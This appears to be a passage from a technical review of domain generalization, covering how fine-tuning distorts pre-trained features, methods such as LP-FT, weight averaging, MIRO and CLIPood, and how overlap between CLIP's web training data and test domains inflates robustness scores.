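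The choice of pre-training data made more difference. Models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% in the worst group of UrbanCars, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which is similarly large but unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. These averages also cover different architectures, so they don't justify Sarridis and colleagues' attribution of the gap to filtering alone. However, filtered and larger datasets also tended to do better in their comparisons of models that differed only in training data.

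Because the models are zero-shot, these errors come from pre-training or from the way the captions describe the classes. Pre-training can bring its own biases to a task, a problem that the rule of Cohen-Wang and colleagues leaves out. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) looks for such biases in large vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. It starts from questions that models got wrong on existing benchmarks and, for each, generates ten pictures with the suspected misleading feature and ten without it. It keeps only cases where at least one model's accuracy differs by 30 points or more between the two sets. The results confirm that current models have such biases but do not estimate how common they are, because the selection keeps only failures.

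Language models also pick up new correlations during fine-tuning, whatever their size. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines the Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the same data. The models learned to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and to leave out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest model showed such patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found a similar result in models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Stronger spurious correlations in the training data made the models, including the larger ones, worse at recalling facts and less likely to decline questions about people they had no information about.

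None of these studies compares a large pre-trained model with an equally large one trained from scratch, so they do not measure what pre-training contributes at this scale. Research on methods for removing bias lacks tests on stronger models. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still tests its new method on a pre-trained ResNet-50 and BERT, so its results do not show how much such a method would add to a stronger model.

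## Fine-tuning: keeping pre-trained features, and what domain objectives add

Fine-tuning can remove much of the robustness that a model gained from pre-training. In *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned several networks with ERM on the five DomainBed datasets. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images averaged 64.2% on unseen domains. A CLIP vision transformer averaged 61.1%, though it was pre-trained on about 300 times as many images. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the same CLIP model's zero-shot score as 69.0%, so training on the source domains lowered its accuracy.

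### How a random final layer distorts the features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces this kind of loss to the final layer. A new task has its own classes, so practitioners usually attach a new final layer with random weights. Its poor first predictions produce large gradients, which change the backbone as well as the final layer. These changes fit the source images, but the features of images from other domains change less. The final layer therefore ends up suited to altered features that those images do not have.

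The argument is exact for a network with two linear layers, f(x) = v · Bx, where the matrix B computes the features and v is the final layer. With squared loss, the gradient for B is

2 Σ (v · Bx − y) v xᵀ

where the sum runs over the training examples (x, y). If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and training never changes Bu. The theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues relies on the same fact, but with two layers it can cause errors, because the unchanged features share a final layer with features that have changed.

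In a small example with two input coordinates, the single pre-trained feature is x₁ + x₂ and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the ideal final weight is 2. Every training input has x₂ = 0. The table shows the result of gradient descent with very small steps. For fine-tuning, the final weight starts at zero.

| Method | Feature after training | Final weight | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
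|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probing | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.60x₁ + x₂ | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

Fine-tuning increases both the final weight and the coefficient of x₁ until their product is 2. The coefficient of x₂ stays at 1, so the output for (0, 1) rises from 0 to only 1.25 during training, below the correct value of 2. Stopping earlier would not help, because the output would be even lower.

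Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear networks. If the pre-trained features are perfect, linear probing reaches zero error in every direction, while fine-tuning from a random final layer keeps some error throughout training. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on data like the training data because, unlike linear probing, it can adjust the features.

Their remedy, LP-FT, does linear probing first and then fine-tunes the whole network. The final layer already fits the features when fine-tuning begins, so the gradients are small and the backbone changes little. In the example above, the second stage would change nothing.

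They tested the three methods on ten shifts, using networks pre-trained with CLIP or without labels. In Living-17, the test images show different kinds of the same animals as the training images, such as polar bears instead of black bears. CIFAR-10.1 is a new set of images collected by closely following the CIFAR-10 procedure, and STL is a separate dataset with mostly the same classes as CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

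| Training data and test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17, tested on other kinds of the animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet sketches, tested on three other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
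| Mean of all ten shifted test sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Mean on data like the training data | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely resemble their training data. Excluding DomainNet reduces linear probing's average lead from 6.9 to 5.0 points. Distortion may not explain all of the DomainNet gap. On DomainNet, linear probing was also more accurate on new sketches (89.4% against 84.5%), perhaps because the training set had only about 20,000 images.

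Kumar and colleagues also tested the explanation. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, when they used target data to choose the learning rate and stopping point. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training data only 13% further than those of the shifted images. LP-FT moved both kinds of features 17 to 19 times less than fine-tuning did. The LP-FT result is stronger evidence for the remedy than the 13% difference is for the theory.

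LP-FT does not always help. In Cha and colleagues' DomainBed experiments with an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50, it averaged 63.3%, slightly below ERM's 64.2%. Kumar and colleagues expect linear probing to beat fine-tuning only if the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large, and found that fine-tuning could do better with a weaker pre-trained model. ImageNet features may not be good enough for sketches and cartoons. DomainBed also trains on several domains at once, which probably leaves fewer features unchanged.

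### Averaging the weights

A second way to limit the damage is to average the network's weights over the course of training:

θ̄ = (1/T) Σ θₜ

Here θₜ is all the weights at step t, and T is the number of steps included. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

The usual explanation is that averaging finds flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely raise the loss. A new domain has a somewhat different loss surface, and a network in a flat minimum is more likely to have a low loss there too. *SWAD* (2021) builds on stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights a network passes through while the learning rate is high enough to move it between minima. SWAD averages them more often and uses the loss on held-out source data to decide when to start and stop. Model parameter averaging (MPA) is simpler, skipping the first few hundred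 steps and averaging the weights from all later ones.

Another explanation is that the weight average includes weights from early in training, so the final network stays closer to its pre-trained state. The results fit this explanation but don't distinguish it from the first. Cha and colleagues report that, with the ImageNet ResNet-50, SWAD raised ERM's average score by 2.7 points, from 64.2% to 66.9%. Adding CORAL's invariance penalty to SWAD raised it a further 0.4 points, to 67.3%. With a larger network pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, SWAD raised ERM's average score from 68.0% to 73.2%.

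### Penalties for leaving the pre-trained state

Cha and colleagues' own method, MIRO, penalises changes to the features directly. They start from an ideal network that works in every possible domain and ask the fine-tuned network to preserve as much information as possible about that network's features. Nobody has such a network, so they substitute the pre-trained one. In the version they use in practice, the training loss is

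R(f) + λ · average of Σₖ [ log σₖ² + (zₖ − zₖ⁰)² / σₖ² ]

where zₖ is feature k of an image in the current network and zₖ⁰ is the same feature in a frozen copy of the pre-trained network. The average is over training images, and the sum covers features from several layers. Training also sets the variances σₖ². A large variance makes it cheap to change a feature, but the logarithm makes large variances costly. The learned variances were larger in later layers, so the early layers stayed close to their pre-trained state while the later ones adapted to the task.

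| Pre-trained network | ERM | MIRO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.2 | 65.9 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 44.9 | 61.2 |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 61.1 | 73.7 |
| RegNet, Instagram | 68.0 | 74.1 |

MIRO helped most when the pre-trained network had the most useful features to preserve. Increasing λ improved accuracy with the CLIP and Instagram networks, but with the ImageNet network it lowered accuracy on cartoons and sketches, which ImageNet barely contains. Staying close to the pre-trained network is useful only if that network already handles the target domain well. On Camelyon17, where the images look nothing like ImageNet, MIRO gained only 0.7 points. L²-SP, an older method that penalises changes to the weights instead of the features, scored 63.6% with the ImageNet ResNet-50, slightly below ERM.

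During fine-tuning, *CLIPood* (2023) keeps CLIP's zero-shot method of comparing images with the text vectors of the class names. Training therefore starts with a final layer that already works instead of a random one. This change alone did better than standard fine-tuning on most test domains. CLIPood also adds to the loss a margin based on how the class names relate to one another, which gained 1.2 points on DomainNet, and it averages the fine-tuned weights with the pre-trained ones.

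### ERM++: better ordinary training

Several of these techniques are so simple that they could be part of the baseline. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, combined them with other changes to ordinary training:

- Training continues until accuracy on held-out source data stops improving. The learning rate then drops by a factor of ten, and training stops when accuracy levels off for the third time. DomainBed instead uses a fixed and fairly small number of steps.
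- A second run uses the same schedule on all the source data, including the part held out in the first run.
- The new final layer trains alone for several hundred steps before the rest of the network, as in a short version of LP-FT.
- The final network uses averaged weights (MPA).
- The backbone starts from stronger pre-trained weights. For the ResNet-50 these come from ImageNet training with AugMix, and for the vision transformer they come from DINOv2, which learns from images without labels.
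- ResNets update their normalisation statistics during fine-tuning, and vision transformers train only their attention layers.

With a ResNet-50, ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy on the DomainBed datasets, compared with 64.2% for ordinary ERM, 64.5% for CORAL, and 68.1% for MIRO with SWAD, the best earlier combination. ERM++ includes a second training run on all the source data. Without that run it scored 67.7%, so its lead over MIRO with SWAD depends on using more training images. Adding MIRO improved ERM++ by 0.5 points and ERM by 1.7, which suggests that the benefits of MIRO and ERM++ overlap.

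The vision transformer's average rose much further, from 61.1% to 78.6%. This gain overstates the effect of better training, because the ERM result came from a CLIP model and the ERM++ result from DINOv2. Similarly, some of the ResNet-50's gain comes from the augmentation used to pre-train its AugMix weights.

### CORAL on a CLIP backbone

The CORAL scores in *ERM++* come from earlier work with an older ResNet-50. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested the methods on the same five datasets with a common, stronger backbone. They used a vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

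They also wanted to know how much each method relies on pre-training, so they scored every test image by how well the original model matched it with its correct label:

alignment = u · t / (‖u‖ ‖t‖)

where u is the image's vector before fine-tuning and t is the vector of a caption such as "a photo of a dog". The score is the cosine of the angle between them. They hypothesised that a fine-tuned model does well on an image from a new domain if, and only if, its alignment was already high before fine-tuning.

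They removed images with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise steeply, and called the well-aligned images DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") and the poorly aligned ones DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining"). These names can mislead, because the score does not measure whether an image was in the pre-training data. All methods trained on the full source data, so the split affected only the test images. The table gives mean accuracy over the five datasets, in per cent.

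| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| LP-FT | 66.3 | 72.0 | 47.7 |
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MPA | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with MPA | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the target domain as well | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

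CORAL did not improve on ERM overall. It scored slightly higher on three of the five datasets and about two points lower on PACS and OfficeHome. Both methods scored at least six points below the zero-shot model. Every method that clearly beat the zero-shot model on the full data either averages weights or penalises changes from the pre-trained state, and the two best methods do both.

These results compare CORAL fairly with ERM, but they probably understate how well ordinary fine-tuning can perform. Teterwak and colleagues trained most methods with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the DomainBed default, and gave CORAL a single penalty weight. For CLIPood they used the original settings, with a learning rate that Lyou and colleagues list as 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. A lower learning rate keeps a network closer to its pre-trained state, so some of CLIPood's 12.6-point lead over ERM may come from the lower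 rate.

To see how much depends on pre-training, Teterwak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights with MPA. This model averaged 28.0%, against 73.6% for the CLIP transformer trained with the same method. The architectures also differ, but that is unlikely to account for most of the 46-point gap.

### Does fine-tuning teach anything new?

Alignment predicted accuracy well. CLIPood scored 27.6 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. When Teterwak and colleagues instead split the data by how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbour in the pre-training data, accuracy on the two parts differed by only about six points on average. They conclude that current methods mainly exploit features from pre-training and do not learn new ones that generalise.

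Part of the gap exists because the poorly aligned images are harder for any model. Even the network trained on the target domain scored 15.2 points lower on them than on the well-aligned images. Comparing CLIPood with this network is therefore more informative than looking at raw scores. CLIPood trailed it by 6.3 points on well-aligned images and by 18.7 on poorly aligned ones.

Much of that shortfall comes from TerraIncognita, the camera-trap dataset. CLIPood scored 19.9% on its poorly aligned images, against 83.2% for the network trained on the target domain. The pattern remains but is much weaker over the other four datasets, where CLIPood was 0.4 points behind on well-aligned images and 7.6 points behind on poorly aligned ones. On OfficeHome's poorly aligned images, it was two points ahead.

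CLIPood's gains over the zero-shot model also weaken the claim that fine-tuning teaches nothing new. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5.7 points on well-aligned images and by 9.0 on poorly aligned ones. On PACS, Teterwak and colleagues counted which zero-shot predictions changed:

| PACS images | Zero-shot errors that CLIPood corrected | Correct zero-shot predictions that CLIPood lost |
|---|---|---|
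| Well aligned | 70 of 211 | 179 of 8,410 |
| Poorly aligned | 62 of 160 | 15 of 905 |

Fine-tuning did more harm than good on well-aligned images, but on poorly aligned ones it corrected more than a third of the errors and introduced few new ones. It seems to teach the model something useful for new domains, but far less than training on the target domain would.

The study has two main limitations. The full comparison uses one backbone, and two others are tested on only two datasets with one method. Teterwak and colleagues also chose the 0.21 threshold by eye after seeing where accuracy improved, which tends to exaggerate the difference between the two groups. They released the scores so other researchers can try other thresholds.

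### Invariance in the classifier only

An invariance objective might still help a CLIP model if it left the backbone's features intact. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, argue that penalties such as DANN's are harmful because they apply to all the features. The model learned to recognise many styles during pre-training, and forcing its features to be the same in every style can discard details that help with classification.

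Their method, CLIP-DCA, therefore trains the backbone to recognise styles and asks only the classifier to ignore them. It attaches two output layers to the image encoder, one for the class and one for the domain. To supply many domains, Son and colleagues generated 4,096 images in 512 styles, such as pixel art, with a diffusion model, and had a language model describe each style. The domain output learns to match these descriptions. A further penalty reduces the correlation between the class output and the domain output:

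Ω = Σᵢ corr(cᵢ, dᵢ)²

where cᵢ and dᵢ are the i-th coordinates of the two outputs. The penalty compares only matching coordinates, so it encourages the two outputs to carry different information but does not guarantee it.

Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, many with different classes. For the results below, they first trained the model to forget DomainNet's styles, to limit the advantage of having seen similar images in pre-training. The table gives mean accuracy over the 33 datasets. For the second column, they added 595,000 captioned images to the fine-tuning data.

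| Method | ImageNet only | With captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 49.0 |
| DANN | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6 | 52.1 |

DANN scored 1.1 to 1.5 points below ordinary fine-tuning, which agrees with the CORAL result. CLIP-DCA gained three to five points. The generated images alone do not explain this gain, because accuracy stayed at 49.0% to 49.1% when Son and colleagues trained with the style descriptions but without the correlation penalty. Adding the penalty raised it to 50.8%, or to 52.1% when the text encoder also learned about styles. An invariance objective can therefore improve the accuracy of a model with a strong backbone when it applies only to the classifier.

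The gain has limits. When Son and colleagues started from the original CLIP model, every method that fine-tuned the whole network, including CLIP-DCA, did worse than zero-shot CLIP on the datasets least like ImageNet. The older methods can also be uneven. After the forgetting step, MIRO reached 74.1% on ImageNet, against 69.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but only 33.2% on ImageNet-R, against 52.6%. MIRO used a new linear classifier in this test, while ordinary fine-tuning kept CLIP's text vectors, so the final layer may again explain part of the difference.

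### Smaller gains over linear probing

When ERM damages the backbone, comparing a method with ERM can make the method look better than it is. Lyou and colleagues used linear probing as the baseline instead, across a range of backbones. Their comparison includes VL2V, which trains a network to reproduce a mixture of CLIP's image and text vectors. The table gives mean accuracy over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, calculated from the scores they list for each dataset.

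| Backbone and pre-training | Linear probing | MIRO | CLIPood | VL2V | Lyou and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 65.4 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| DeiT, ImageNet | 74.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.5 | 86.0 |
| Swin, ImageNet-21K | 78.5 | 79.2 | 71.1 | 79.3 | 89.5 |
| DINOv2 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 80.1 | 78.7 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 89.0 |

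On the weakest backbone, the three older methods beat linear probing by four to seven points. On the Swin and DINOv2 backbones, the best of them beat it by about one point, and CLIPood scored 7.4 points below it on Swin. None of the three uses an invariance penalty, so these results concern specialised fine-tuning in general. They still show that a method can beat ERM by a wide margin but barely beat a baseline that keeps the backbone frozen.

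The exception is Lyou and colleagues' own method, which does aim for invariance. It pulls each image's features towards a fixed text vector for its class, such as the vector of "a photo of a dog". A further term rewards agreement among images of the same class:

L_comp = − average over classes of ‖z̄ₖ‖

where z̄ₖ is the mean of the unit-length feature vectors of class k in a batch. This mean has length 1 if all the vectors point the same way and is close to 0 if they are scattered. Since the images come from several source domains, the term favours features that are the same for a sketched dog and a photographed one. It resembles matching features within each class, but it needs no domain labels.

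Adding this term raised accuracy on DomainNet with the CLIP backbone from 60.3% to 75.2%. The text vectors mattered more when there were more classes. With a ResNet-50, replacing them with random vectors lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 76.6% on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, and from 58.3% to 36.4% on DomainNet, which has 345.

These are by far the strongest results for an invariance objective on pre-trained backbones, but they are hard to reconcile with Teterwak and colleagues' figures. The method scored 93.2% on OfficeHome and 75.8% on DomainNet without target data, while Teterwak and colleagues' CLIP network of the same size reached 86.2% and 70.4% even after training on the target domain. Different pre-trained weights and learning rates may explain some of this. Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that overlap between pre-training data and the benchmarks makes it hard to tell how much of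 any gain is true generalisation. However, their method also beat linear probing by almost five points with DINOv2, which they consider less exposed to this problem.

### Street scenes

Research on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, has moved in the same direction. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews more than 40 methods that train on computer-generated street scenes and are tested on real ones. Older methods are mostly designed to learn features from the training scenes that will generalise, while newer ones start from a large pre-trained model and are designed to preserve features that already generalise.

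The standard measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over classes. After training on scenes from the video game GTA5, the best method with an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-101 averaged 48.0% on three real datasets, only 0.9 points above the best result from early 2023. SoRA, which adjusts a small part of a DINOv2 model's weights, reached 68.3%. The DINOv2 network is also much larger, so pre-training is not the only difference.

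The DINOv2 results also show roughly how much removing style adds on a strong backbone. Rein, which trains small added modules and leaves the pre-trained weights frozen, scored 64.3%. SET and FADA build on the same idea but also normalise some of the features to suppress style. They scored 65.8% and 66.1%. These gains of 1.5 and 1.8 points are an upper estimate of what the normalisation adds, because both methods also changed the modules in other ways. SoRA, which does not suppress style, scored higher than both.

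## How much of the robustness comes from having seen the test domain

ImageNet-Sketch was designed to test whether a model trained on photographs can recognise drawings. It may not test this for CLIP, because CLIP's training images came from the internet and probably included many drawings. Domain contamination occurs when pre-training data includes images from the domain later used as the unseen test. It is harder to detect than duplicated test images, because a training set can leave out every picture in ImageNet-Sketch and still contain millions of other sketches.

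### Which part of CLIP's training matters

CLIP differs from ordinary image classifiers in several ways, any of which could explain its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images with captions.

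Earlier experiments had already ruled out the number of images, which changes accuracy but not effective robustness.

To test whether the captions made CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some networks on these image-text pairs with CLIP's method and others on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most shifts, both kinds of network fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models.

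Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a more varied set of images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models. They pre-trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a method similar to MoCo, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same dataset, and its effective robustness was similar.

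Prompts and contrastive training also failed to explain the robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing in a random classifier had the same effect. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness.

That leaves the choice of images, but it is still unclear which property of the images matters. Varied images might teach a network features that work in any style, or CLIP might do well on sketches simply because it trained on sketches.

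### Removing near-duplicates

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested a narrow version of the second explanation. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified sketches with up to 69% accuracy when they had duplicates in the training data, and with 35% accuracy when no training image was similar. This gap alone is weak evidence that the duplicates helped, since commonly drawn objects may also be easier to recognise.

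They therefore removed the similar images and retrained CLIP from scratch. The starting point was LAION-200M, a version of the collection without internal duplicates, with ImageNet's training images added. Similarity, sim, was the cosine between two images' vectors in an existing CLIP model. For each test image t, they deleted every LAION image x with

sim(t, x) > max over z in ImageNet of sim(t, z)

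After this step, no training image resembles a test image more closely than ImageNet's own images do. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images removed from LAION-200M | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
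| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points. A model with the same standard accuracy but trained only on ImageNet would score about 14% on sketches, so CLIP still had an advantage of about 30 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that highly similar images are not the main reason for CLIP's performance.

They were careful not to claim they had measured accuracy on an unseen domain. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects. Removing every sketch would have required a reliable way to recognise one, and they were unsure what should count, for example whether to include a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

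### Removing a whole domain

A year later, much the same team built such a classifier. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, hand-labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Photographs and realistic computer graphics count as natural because they keep fine texture, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. Collages and photographs with large drawn elements count as ambiguous. One annotator labelled the images. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of those.

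The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images and kept two. The one for natural images is a fine-tuned CLIP model, and the one for renditions uses the density-ratio method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues had used to split test sets. Each accepts an image only above a confidence threshold, set so that 98% of the accepted validation images were correct. At these thresholds, the classifiers accept only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions. The team ran them on LAION-200M to create two datasets, LAION-Natural with about 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million. The other 64% of the collection went into neither.

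The classifiers also show how much test-domain data remained after the near-duplicate experiment. The lower figure in each row comes from the strict thresholds and the higher one from the default thresholds.

| Training set | Share of renditions |
|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 7.9–13.9% |
| LAION-200M after removing near-duplicates | 6.4–11.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.4–1.2% |

Most of the renditions, at least 12 million, had survived. The test sets were mixed as well. In hand-labelled samples of 1,000 images each, 101 of DomainNet's paintings were natural images and 111 of its photographs were renditions. The team therefore used the same classifiers to make cleaned versions of the test sets.

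They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. The next table shows mean accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
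| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on the random sample. Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions restored accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests, about four points higher than on the cleaned versions, probably because the originals include photographs and borderline cases.

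The replacement experiment is more convincing than the comparison with the random sample. A random sample contains many ambiguous images, such as photographs with drawn elements, which could help a model connect the two styles. The mixed datasets exclude the ambiguous images that the classifiers can detect, and models trained on these datasets did just as well. The team did not control which objects appear in each dataset, so the added renditions may show more of the tested classes. This is unlikely to explain a gain of 23 points, since accuracy on natural images of mostly the same classes hardly changed.

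Dataset size made little difference to this gap. From 4 million to 57 million training images, models trained without renditions reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples on most rendition tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the ratio to hold at larger scales. Its steadiness across these sizes supports this, but the largest of these datasets is only a seventh the size of CLIP's.

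The model trained on LAION-Natural learned something that carries over to renditions, since it scored 17.8% and guessing would score 1% or less on nearly all these tests. But its effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R was much lower than that of the models trained on random samples, and fairly close to that of ImageNet-trained networks.

### How many renditions are enough

Natural images help more with recognising renditions than the 17.8% suggests. When the team added renditions to natural datasets of different sizes, the models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Large general datasets reduce the number of examples needed from a new domain, even if they cannot replace those examples. Adding renditions also slightly raised accuracy on natural images, but the gains quickly shrank as more were added.

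The best mixture for both kinds of test is less certain, because the paper reports it inconsistently. A figure caption puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:1 and 3:1, while the main text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1. The two ranges overlap only at 1:1.

### Other styles in place of the missing one

Training on photographs alone is a severe test, because CLIP would already have been trained on paintings, cartoons, diagrams and much else before it was tested on a new domain. To study this situation, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on a dataset of mostly natural images with chosen styles from DomainNet added, keeping the total size comparable. The table shows accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

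| Images added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding images in four other styles, but no sketches, to the pre-training data closed 43% of the gap between the first and last rows. More varied pre-training data therefore helps with a domain that is missing from it, which the comparison between natural images and renditions could not show.

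In the third row, adding some sketches surprisingly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. Because only some of the possible answers appeared as sketches in training, it could learn that a sketch must show one of those. This resembles the experiment by Sivaprasad and colleagues in which a network labelled every sketch a giraffe. When the added sketches showed objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%, as expected if the shortcut was the cause.

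The fourth row may also explain why CLIP lost so little when near-duplicates were removed. The remaining data still contained sketches of many other things, and natural images of the tested objects. Kempf and colleagues propose that CLIP combined the two, an ability they call compositional generalisation, though they say other causes still need to be ruled out.

This ability has limits. A model trained on four other styles and on quick line drawings of some classes scored 50.7% on drawings of those classes but only 1.7% on drawings of the remaining classes. On clip art, training on other styles gave 27.4%, and adding clip art of the tested classes raised this to 36.6%. The base datasets had at most about 10 million images, so a much larger model might combine styles better.

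The experiments also qualify the finding that captions do not matter. Classifiers trained with labels instead of captions became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP models were consistently more robust. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be the reason.

### An illusion or a remedy

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains. They consider domain generalisation unsolved even for very large datasets, and want it to become a central benchmark again.

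A practitioner may reply that covering more domains is itself a remedy. Someone who needs a model that recognises sketches gains 23 points by adding renditions to the training data, whether or not this counts as generalisation. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that dataset design is a promising route to robustness. Judging by the record of invariance objectives, collecting web images is also easier than inventing an objective that works.

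The reply holds for sketches but not for domains that the web covers poorly. On Dong and colleagues' kitchen videos, the best of five zero-shot models (a version of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model) recognised only 39.7% of the actions, 20 points below ERM. A hospital with a new scanner is in a similar position, because few of its images will be on the internet.

It is therefore fair to call a high ImageNet-Sketch score an "illusion" as evidence of robustness to unseen domains, but the word is too strong for the models themselves. They transfer some of what they learn from photographs to drawings, and more when they have trained on several other styles. The practical danger is using a score on sketches to predict accuracy at the new hospital.

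### What contamination does to comparisons with invariance objectives

An invariance penalty uses only the source domains, whereas a CLIP model may have trained on millions of captioned sketches. When zero-shot CLIP beats a network trained with CORAL or IRM on an ImageNet backbone, CLIP is the better choice for sketches, but the comparison doesn't show which method makes better use of the source domains.

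Comparisons that use the same backbone for every method are fairer, since every method starts with the same contamination. That contamination can still affect the ranking, because a backbone that already handles the target style favors methods that preserve it, such as MIRO and weight averaging. The split by alignment that Teterwak and colleagues introduced is one attempt to account for this effect.

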